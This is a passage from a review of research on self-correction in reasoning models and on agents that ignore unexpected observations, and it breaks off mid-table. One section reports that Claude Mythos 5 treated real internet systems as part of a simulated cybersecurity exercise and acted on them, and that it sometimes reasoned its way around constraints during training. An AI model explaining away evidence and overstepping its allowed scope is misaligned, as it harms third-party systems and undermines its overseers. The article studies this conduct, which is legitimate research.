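In mathematics, training changed the effect of revision on accuracy from a loss of 11.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, although the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to fix. A better prompt could have prevented much of the same damage, since the untrained model lost only 1.0 point with the prompts from *Self-Refine*. The programming result is better evidence of learned self-correction, because most of the improvement there came from fixing more wrong answers.

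Kumar and colleagues also trained the mathematics model with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers. Its first answers were 61.8% accurate, and revision lowered this to 59.4%. This loss of 2.4 points is much smaller than the untrained model's loss of 11.2. In this experiment, rewarding single answers didn't teach the model to correct itself, but it didn't make revision more harmful either.

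SCoRe's bonus can give the model an incentive to get its first answer wrong. Over both attempts, the model earns 1 + α for fixing a wrong answer and 2 for keeping a right one, so the incentive exists when α is above 1. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) shows that even a plain reward for the final answer weakens the incentive to be right at first. With s and f again the shares of right answers spoiled and wrong answers fixed, a right first answer leads to a right final answer with probability 1 − s, and a wrong one does so with probability f. Being right at first therefore raises the chance of reward by only 1 − s − f, which shrinks as the model gets better at fixing errors. In experiments on questions about videos, training with this reward turned reflection from harmful to helpful, while the accuracy of first answers stayed flat. In mathematics, SCoRe's bonus did not visibly harm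 first answers, which scored 60.0% with or without it.

Papers such as *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) still use SCoRe for comparison. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) supports SCoRe's case against imitation, since training on examples with planted errors did not produce self-correction even when those errors covered the plausible mistakes. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) combined training on a model's own critiques with rewards for useful reflection. This improved accuracy and self-correction, but models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little from the critiques.

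### The "aha moment"

SCoRe rewards self-correction explicitly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that self-correction could also emerge without such a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model, without showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's reasoning grew much longer.

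During training, DeepSeek's model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often. In one example, an intermediate version is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After some algebra it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again. DeepSeek presented this as evidence that, given the right incentives, a model can develop advanced problem-solving strategies by itself. But the model restarts with the same step as before, squaring both sides, and its more frequent use of "wait" doesn't show that rethinking produced the right answers.

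d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments throughout training. They trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, sampled solutions every 50 steps, and had GPT-4o mark those in which the model abandoned one strategy for another. Among more than a million solutions to mathematics problems, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, 6.3% contained such a shift, and shifts did not become more frequent with training.

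In mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of solutions with a shift and 32.7% of those without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8, so much of it arose because shifts are more common on hard problems. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts cause errors, since a model may change strategy because its attempt is already going badly. Their models gained only 4 to 8 points in mathematics from training, compared with R1-Zero's 62, so they may never have reached the stage that DeepSeek described.

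When the researchers added a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics did rise, from 32.2% to 40.6%. By their counts, it fixed about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones. It gained only because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also found that adding "Wait" can make models correct errors in their own output that they would otherwise miss. This fits Silver and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability already present.

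### How often reflection changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what reflection contributes to finished reasoning models. They collected 3,427 attempts from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH500. More than half of the attempts were on the two AIME sets, which contain only 30 problems each, because each model attempted every AIME problem 32 times.

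Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each chain of reasoning and listed the lines that stated a possible answer to the problem. A separate program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong, so gpt-oss-120b did not have to solve the problem or judge the answers. Four people examined 426 of the candidates, taken from 100 attempts, and accepted 94% of them. They checked only candidates the model had found, so this figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

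Kang and colleagues treated the text between two successive candidates as one reflection and sorted reflections into five types.

| Candidate before | Candidate after | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models less than 2% were corrective. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. (Their average token counts imply a somewhat lower range, about 15% to 41%.)

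The 90% figure sounds worse than it is. The extractor recorded every restatement, so if a model wrote "the answer is 38" and then put 38 in a box, that counted as a confirmatory reflection. The models' first candidate answers were also right 62% to 89% of the time, so even a perfect checker would have confirmed most of them.

A more useful measure is how often a wrong first answer stays wrong after reflection. Kang and colleagues don't report this, but we can use their accuracies to estimate the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects. If reflection raises accuracy from A to A′, the net share corrected is (A′ − A) / (1 − A). The share is net because any right answers that reflection made wrong offset some of the corrections. The distilled models in the table learned by imitating the output of other reasoning models.

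| Model | Training | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | Reinforcement | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reinforcement | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small | Reinforcement | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Reinforcement | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
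| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |

Most wrong first answers therefore seem to lead to wrong final answers, whether the model learned by reinforcement or by imitation. The averages combine very different results for easy and hard problems. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the net share repaired was 4% on AIME 2024, 19% on Olympiad Bench and 67% on MATH500, the easiest set. On the hardest problems, a model may fail to correct itself because it can't find the right answer, rather than because of a confirmation-style error. The MATH500 figure may be too high, because the extractor may have mistaken some intermediate results for answers and so counted repairs that didn't happen. Fewer than 5% of this model's first answers there were wrong, while the people checking the extractor rejected 6% of its candidates.

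Reflecting after the first candidate answer improves accuracy somewhat. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect that answer and used it to stop Qwen3-8B there. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH500, the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Models also reflected more on easier problems. Magistral-Small stated an average of 9.3 candidate answers per attempt on MATH500 and 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024.

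Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first complete solution in a chain of reasoning with later ones and reached a harsher conclusion. By their figures for five models on AIME 2025, when the first solution was wrong, later solutions were also wrong 92% to 95% of the time. Later solutions also spoiled right answers about two to four times as often as they fixed wrong ones. This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues, who found that reflection improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same problems by 2.9 points. A model may try a bad alternative and still return to its first answer before finishing, which could explain the difference. The two studies agree that wrong first answers usually stay wrong. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less correction in DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after answering repaired only five failed answers, all by changing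 the format.

### What training on reflection improves

Training on text full of reflection works well, which is odd if reflection corrects so few answers. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions by Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting the solutions off at the first through sixth candidate answer and having the model finish from there, so the sets differed in how much reflection each example contained. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest examples covered 6,754 problems and the one with the longest covered 3,405.

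Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on each set of solutions. Models trained on solutions cut at the sixth candidate scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on solutions cut at the first. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points of this gain, and reflection only 0.3. When the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15, or almost a third. Whether nearly all the benefit comes from better first answers therefore depends on which model wrote the solutions. The researchers suspect that longer reflection exposes a model to more ways of solving each problem.

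Those examples mostly repeat a right answer, so they could hardly have taught the models to correct errors. A second experiment therefore used 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both a solution that corrected an error and one that only confirmed a right answer. The researchers varied the share of correcting solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. In the trained Llama model, the chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%, with the highest value at a 25% share. Training on more correcting solutions did not make the Qwen model better at correcting errors either.

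These experiments used imitation, but Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, and it suggests that the training neither created nor removed the habit of confirming answers. Reflection may have become slightly more effective, because it contributed about as much as before although fewer wrong answers were left to fix.

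Both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before their own reinforcement learning began, so they may have acquired their style of reflection from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore measures what further reinforcement learning adds, and doesn't show how it would change a model without that history.

### Corrections made before the first answer

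All these measurements start after a model has given a complete answer. If a model notices a dropped minus sign partway through its reasoning and fixes it, the correction counts only as part of a good first answer. So if reinforcement learning improved this kind of correction, Kang and colleagues' method would show only better first answers. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats reflection during reasoning and reflection after an answer as separate categories.

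Some evidence suggests that models correct themselves more readily in the earlier phase. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal that it had made an error. When the model was still working on its first solution, it truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, it usually made a "fake correction" (64.2%), changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic, or refused to change anything (31.1%). The experiment tests how the model responds to a warning rather than whether it can find errors alone. But R1 recovered from most errors planted early in its solutions, as described in the previous section, which also suggests that reasoning models can correct themselves before they commit to an answer.

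Even before a model states an answer, much of its reasoning may not change the answer it prefers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models at successive steps of their reasoning and forced them to answer. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the models gave the same answer at every step as they did with no reasoning. On the other half, the answer changed at least once, so these models did revise answers before writing them down.

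### Why models keep checking

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines steps that merely affirm earlier reasoning, which it calls self-affirmation reflections. The words that open these steps, typically "wait", have a lower probability on average than those that open other reflections, perhaps because the model was almost as likely to continue without rechecking. The researchers therefore blocked "wait" whenever its probability was low, which shortened the output of five reasoning models by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no loss of accuracy. This shows that some reflection is dispensable, but the method keeps the more probable reflections, which may be the useful ones.

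A model may also keep checking because its reasoning disagrees with a quick guess. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, forced reasoning models to answer without reasoning and compared these guesses with the models' reasoned answers. Models wrote at least 21% more when the two were further apart, even though they took about as long to reach a first answer while reasoning.

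To test whether the guess caused the extra checking, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the context of a distilled 14-billion-parameter model as soon as it reached an answer. The model's remaining reasoning shrank by 31% to 53%, while its accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Deleting the question removes a trigger for the guess, but it also prevents the model from checking its answer against the problem. In a further experiment, however, they trained guesses into the model directly, and wrong guesses lengthened its reasoning while accurate ones shortened it.

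When their reasoning contradicted their first guess, the models kept checking, but they seldom replaced the reasoned answer with the guess. The first guess mostly made them take longer to answer. It did not lead them to dismiss the contradicting reasoning, as it would in a person with confirmation bias.

### Repeating an error on an open-ended task

A model that retries a mathematics problem may find the one right answer by chance. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable results and many ways to break the rules. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test. In the best-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and only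 one right answer, and the models could not copy questions from existing tests.

Three language models judged the results. When a question failed, the model that had supplied it was told so, explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first. A few kinds of failure were very common, so 75% would have matched if the failures had fallen at random among the kinds observed. When models failed again after explaining an error, they therefore repeated it more often than chance would predict. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known question from the existing test, asserted that it wasn't part of any such test, and then made the same choice with the same justification on its second try.

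The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%, partly because the models got another try at each failed question. Asking for a replacement without giving advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Models marketed as reasoning models improved no more than the others, though a comparison between different models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

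## Agents that see an unexpected observation and carry on

The reasoning models in the previous section rarely changed their answers when they rechecked them, perhaps partly because they had no new information. An agent gets new information after every action. Some of it is what the agent was looking for, such as the contents of a file it opened, and some of it is unexpected. Experiments from 2026 show that agents often don't use unexpected information, even when it contradicts what they believe or would solve the whole task.

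### A solution left in the environment

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent would come across it. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-bench Verified (bug reports from real code repositories) and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated mail, music and payment apps). In the first two benchmarks, the solution was a script named solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, which the help page described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

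Each agent attempted every task ten times. An attempt counted as a discovery if the output of any command revealed the solution, for example in a list of files. It counted as an interaction if the agent issued a command that referred to the solution, usually to read or run it. For each task, the researchers estimated the chance of at least one discovery in k attempts, and then averaged over tasks:

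discovery@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number that included a discovery, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Interaction@k uses the same formula, except that c is the number of attempts that included an interaction. When k is 1, the formula reduces to c / n. If an agent opens the solution in three of ten attempts, its interaction@1 is 30%, but its interaction@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. An agent that usually ignores the solution can therefore still have a high interaction@k when k is large.

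The table shows discovery@1 followed by interaction@1.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on command-line tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The agents had room to improve, since gpt-oss-120b passed between 40% and 46% of attempts on each benchmark without the solutions. Adding the solutions raised its pass rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified.

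Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. That is clearly true on two of the benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned model opened the solution in about 63% of the attempts in which they saw it. However, the Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they found before starting work, so an agent that left solution.sh unopened was also disobeying an instruction.

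In one AppWorld task, the user wanted to send a phone message to roommates and friends who had no account with the payment app Venmo. The prompt required the agent to read the help page first, which is why discovery rates on this benchmark are so high. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b then listed the available apps, including "amazon, file_system, gmail, phone, simple_note, solution". It decided the phone app could find the contacts and opened that app's help page. It then looked up how to search the contacts, realized it had to log in, and looked up the login command. It never tried the solution command. Each step was sensible, but the agent used only the parts of the help page it needed for the plan it already had.

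### Whether the agents were refusing to cheat

An agent might ignore a solution because it considers using it cheating or suspects a trap, so a low interaction rate could be a sign of good conduct. To test this, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify what agents wrote in the three turns after seeing a solution that they went on to ignore. It classified no agent as voicing suspicion. For any model and benchmark, agents stated a preference for solving the task independently in at most 4.9% of these attempts.

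GLM-4.7 never mentioned the solution in its reasoning in 76% to nearly 100% of such attempts. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned it in half of the attempts, a less extreme result, and in another 45% it mentioned the solution without planning to look at it. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them.

This doesn't rule out refusal, because a model trained to leave answer keys alone might do so without giving a reason. Better evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, where the researchers also put the solution in a file called README.md, a common name for ordinary documentation. An agent avoiding answer keys should have opened README.md more often than solution.sh, but gpt-oss-120b opened them at nearly the same rate, in 37.5% and 37.1% of attempts. Refusal is harder to rule out on AppWorld, the benchmark with the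 lowest interaction rates, because the command's description revealed its purpose and the paper reports no similar test.

The researchers also gave gpt-oss-120b increasingly direct help on Terminal-Bench.

| Help given to the agent | Opened the solution | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Solution file in the working directory | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| The same file, and a message on discovery asking whether any observation might be relevant | 53.3% | 60.0% |
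| No file, but the solution in the agent's first thought | – | 61.7% |
| No file, but the solution in the task prompt | – | 76.3% |
| Solution file and an instruction to run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The last three rows show that the agent could usually follow a solution, but they reveal little about its motives, because a user who supplies the solution or orders the agent to run it has also given permission to use it. The second row is more informative because the message asked the agent only to reflect on what it had observed, and the interaction rate rose by 16 points. Many agents had probably not considered whether the file mattered, though some may have taken the message as permission.

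### What made agents more likely to look

More reasoning helped on two of the three benchmarks. When Engländer and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to medium to high, the share of discovered solutions that it opened on Terminal-Bench rose from 18% to 37% to 46%. Between the lowest and highest settings, interaction@1 rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but it never exceeded 0.5% on AppWorld.

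Prompts also helped. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b opened the planted solution in 23.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench. Telling it to explore the environment first raised this to 29.3%, and telling it to investigate every file raised it to 37.1%. The instruction to investigate every file also raised the pass rate on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%.

On SWE-bench Verified, agents opened a smaller share of the solutions they discovered when they had a dedicated file editor as well as a command line. This held for both models tested, in both the SWE-agent and Terminus scaffolds. In SWE-agent, the editor lowered the share for gpt-oss-120b from 18.1% to 8.5%. The paper's summary that removing the editor roughly doubles this share is accurate for SWE-agent, but in Terminus the increase was only about 15% for one model and 55% for the other.

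Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with a familiar editor goes straight into a routine it has learned for that tool. Agents that opened the solution did so at a median of step 18 with the editor and step 15 without it, so the editor seems to do more than delay the discovery of a useful file.

The editor also made the agents much better at fixing bugs. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b resolved 50.8% of the original issues with the editor and 5.8% without it. The paper's claim that the most curious configurations also perform best therefore holds for the prompts but not for the tools.

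Other evidence suggests that agents rely on learned routines. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 trajectories in which four models tried to fix bugs under different instructions. Without a plan in the prompt, the agents followed workflows of their own, which the paper attributes to training, and fixed fewer bugs than with the standard plan. Adding sensible steps early in the plan could make them do worse, especially when those steps didn't fit the model's usual approach. Repeating the standard plan every five steps made agents follow it more closely and fix more bugs.

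### The effect of narrow fine-tuning

Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on different sets of tasks to see how training affects the use of unexpected information. For each training task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and the researchers kept the shortest successful one as a training example. Some copies of the model learned from a wide range of command-line tasks and others from AppWorld tasks. The researchers mixed both sets with an equal share of general tool-use examples. The table shows each group's results on AppWorld with the solutions present, averaged over three training runs.

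| Training tasks | Passed | Opened the solution | Opened it at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied command-line tasks | 34.5% | 6.3% | 41.5% |
| AppWorld tasks | 44.2% | 3.7% | 26.9% |

Narrow training made the model better at AppWorld and less likely to use the solution. All three runs with varied tasks had a higher ten-attempt interaction rate than any run with AppWorld tasks, so the difference is probably not due to one unusual run.

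This training was supervised, so the model learned by imitating examples, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But the researchers kept attempts because they succeeded, regardless of how the agent used its observations, which resembles outcome reward. Choosing the shortest success may also have removed attempts in which the agent looked around more.

Engländer and colleagues suggest that supervised examples teach agents to expect observations that fit their plans, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens this expectation. They didn't test the claim about reinforcement learning. They tried three kinds of supervised training meant to make agents more curious, including training on trajectories in which files disappeared and later returned, but none raised the interaction rate. They also note that a base model, which has only been pre-trained, can't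 operate as an agent, so there is no simple way to measure its curiosity before later training.

### Beliefs before and after an observation

An agent that ignores a planted solution misses a better route but need not believe anything false. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied observations that contradict an agent's beliefs. In one example, an agent in a simulated household sees a knife on a countertop, then reasons that it still needs to find one and searches elsewhere. The paper calls this observational neglect.

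To find out what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then read the model's logits for "yes" and "no", the scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. The calculation has three steps:

s = ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)

b = ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)

A = y(s − b)

Here ℓ is a logit, h is the agent's history, and q is the question. The value b comes from asking the same question with no history, and it captures any preference for "yes" or "no" caused by the wording alone. The true answer y is +1 for yes and −1 for no. A positive A means the belief agrees with the facts, and a larger absolute value means greater confidence.

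Suppose a knife is on the table and the model is asked whether it is there. With the history, the logits are 2 for "yes" and 3 for "no", so s is −1. Without the history, they are 1 and 3, so b is −2 and A is +1. The probe result therefore counts as a correct belief even though the model would still answer "no", because the probe measures the direction in which the history has moved the model. Still, over 100 sampled cases, the probe matched the agent's next thought 96% of the time when that thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

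Wang and colleagues then collected 100 cases of observational neglect in ALFWorld, from agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reinforcement learning. They probed each agent's belief at three points.

| Point in the trajectory | Typical belief |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Close to neutral |
| After the action, before its result | Strongly wrong |
| After the result | Slightly less wrong, but still wrong |

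Both kinds of agent showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues call it belief inertia because the agent keeps the expectation it formed when it acted, even though the result contradicts it.

The paper selected trajectories in which the agent's next thought ignored the observation, and the probe nearly always agrees with the next thought, so it was almost certain to find a wrong belief at the third point. The earlier measurements are more informative, because they suggest that the error arises when the agent acts and anticipates the result. The 100 selected cases also cannot show how common neglect is, but the paper separately reports that it is a predominant fault in failed ALFWorld trajectories and occurs in prompted, supervised and reinforcement-trained agents.

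To test whether agents missed the crucial observation because the history was long, the researchers cut the histories to the last two turns, which still included the observation. Belief inertia persisted in 95% of the cases.

Another test added a description of the environment's true state to the agents' history. The agents' beliefs then became correct, and both kinds of agent completed more tasks. They could therefore act on the facts once they had accepted them. However, some of the improvement may have come from facts in the description that the agents had not yet observed.

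Agents trained only to imitate household trajectories also show belief inertia, so reinforcement learning on those tasks isn't necessary to produce it. That training didn't eliminate it either. Wang and colleagues deliberately picked cases of neglect from both kinds of agent, so the probes can't show whether reinforcement learning made such cases more or less frequent.

### Comparing the result with what the agent expected

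In Wang and colleagues' remedy, called Estimate-Verify-Update, the agent first writes what it expected its last action to do. It then states whether the observation confirms or contradicts this, writes a short description of what it now believes about the environment, and plans its next action from that description. In the example with the knife, it might write that it expected an empty countertop, that the observation contradicts this, and that there is a knife on the countertop.

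The paper calls the first step a prediction, but the agent writes it after the observation has entered its context, so the agent could adjust its stated expectation to fit the result.

The researchers tested Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU) in three simulated environments, two with household tasks and one with school science experiments. They trained two small models by imitation and with GRPO, using a reward for completing the task and a small penalty for invalid actions. The table gives success rates with and without EVU on kinds of tasks that the models had not seen in training.

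| Model and environment | Imitation | Imitation with EVU | GRPO | GRPO with EVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 20.1% | 33.6% | 44.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, VirtualHome | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ScienceWorld | 11.2% | 24.8% | 42.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ALFWorld | 50.7% | 56.7% | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, VirtualHome | 20.0% | 34.4% | 24.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ScienceWorld | 13.7% | 45.3% | 52.8% | 70.8% |

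EVU raised the success rates of the GRPO-trained agents by 5 to 18 points. On VirtualHome, both models did better with imitation and EVU than with GRPO without EVU. This suggests that rewarding the result had not taught these small models to make full use of their observations.

But Estimate-Verify-Update also replaces most of the agent's history with a summary, which could help by itself. In ScienceWorld, MEM1, which only summarizes the history, succeeded on 64.9% of unseen tasks, compared with 70.8% for Estimate-Verify-Update. The Estimate-Verify-Update score matches the one in the last row, which suggests that MEM1 used the same model and training as the GRPO agent there. If so, summarizing could account for about two-thirds of that row's 18-point gain.

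The benefit was smaller for DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that the researchers prompted without further training. When the model already reasoned before every action, adding Estimate-Verify-Update raised its success rate on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 47.6% to 49.8%, or about three more tasks out of 134. When it was asked to reflect several times instead, it used more reasoning tokens and its success rate was 46.3%. As with the written questions discussed earlier, telling the model to think again did not help when it had no particular discrepancy to examine.

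### Replanning after a failed step

Agents can change course when the scaffold reports that a step has failed and prompts them to respond. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested three small models on 104 tasks on live websites. The agent first wrote a plan divided into subgoals, then carried them out by clicking and typing. A separate model call checked whether each subgoal had been achieved. If one was still incomplete after several attempts, the agent received a record of its actions, had to decide whether the plan was worth saving, and wrote a new one.

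Before replanning, the agents often made poor use of feedback. With gpt-5-nano, 34% of actions changed nothing on the page, and about a tenth of failures involved repeating the same action more than three times. In one task, the gpt-5-nano agent had to find deals at an amusement park called Great Escape. It tried to select the park from a menu and received an error. It clicked the menu and tried the same selection again, got the same result, and then repeated both steps.

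A single round of replanning substantially raised the shares of subgoals and tasks completed, both for plans written in ordinary English and for those in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Exact matches with the human steps fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for English plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL plans. The revised plans were still easier to carry out, probably because the agent had by then seen how the website worked. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasted 41% of its actions, made only minimal gains.

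These agents received much more help than the ones that ignored a planted solution or a knife on a countertop. A checker flagged that something had gone wrong, and a prompt required them to decide whether their plan could be saved, so their success doesn't show that they would have noticed the problem on their own. The message prompting gpt-oss-120b to reflect on its observations was a similar but weaker form of help.

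Replanning also gave the agents more attempts. Aghzal and colleagues did not compare it with retrying the original plan, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. The judge was also fallible. The researchers manually checked 50 of its judgments on subgoals and 50 on final results, and agreed with 82% and 86% of them, respectively. They tested only finished models, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning made replanning easier or harder.

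### The same evidence in and out of context

The agents described so far ran on small or older models, but much stronger models can also discount evidence that conflicts with what they believe. In 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise and told it that the environment was a simulation without internet access. In fact, a configuration error let the model reach the real internet. Anthropic first reported in July 2026 that the model had treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In a longer assessment later that year, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward this interpretation.

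The researchers showed each tool output from the incident to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the rest of the trajectory. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident itself, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of outputs. It attributed 72% to the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%. At one point it wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but by the next action it was again fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

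Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original model had been told that it was in a simulation, while the separate instances saw only one output each. But enough evidence should outweigh even a strong initial belief. Suppose the model initially thinks a simulation is a thousand times more likely than the real internet, and each output is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent outputs would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and make the two possibilities about equally likely. The model would need more than five real outputs, which are not fully independent because an elaborate enough simulation could produce all of them, but it saw far more than that over almost 1,900 actions.

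The model instead became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the trajectory at many points and asked it about this. Shortly after the model had settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 the share had dropped to about 15%, and it later stayed near zero for a long stretch.

Anthropic also edited the evidence and let the model continue from there. When stronger signs of the real internet appeared just before the model committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of continuations, about as often as before. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from following the original plan.

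A reminder about which systems were part of the exercise worked best when it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The effect may help explain why repeating the plan every few steps helped the coding agents studied by Liu and colleagues.

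As the developer, Anthropic could also check for biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, which outside researchers usually can't do. An automatic classifier flagged training episodes in which Mythos 5 recognized a constraint but argued its way around it. These made up 3.4% of episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end. The newer Claude Opus 5 improved during reinforcement learning in simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, including explaining away signs that a target was real. Its average score fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. These results give no sign that reinforcement learning made the fault worse in either model. But the earliest measurements date from after that training had begun, and Anthropic did not find out why the fault was so severe in Mythos 5.

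## Research agents and evidence against their hypotheses

Mythos 5 explained away signs of the real internet during an exercise in which it wasn't asked to question its assumptions. In scientific research, questioning assumptions is central to the task. A research agent should propose an explanation, look for evidence that could refute it, and revise the explanation if it finds any. Studies from 2026 found that agents often fail to do this, but the largest study's figures include both serious and harmless failures.

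*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In four of them, such as molecular simulation, the agent mostly follows a known procedure. In a fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, it must search among many possible routes. In the other three, it must form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, the positive ions in a solution, or the wiring of a hidden circuit.

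The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and actions as a single text. The other scaffold uses the structured tool calls built into the models' interfaces. The best combinations of model and scaffold scored close to perfect on some guided procedures, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the spectra and ion tasks.

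### Turning a trajectory into a graph

To study how agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the ReAct trajectories.

| Label | What it marks |
|---|---|
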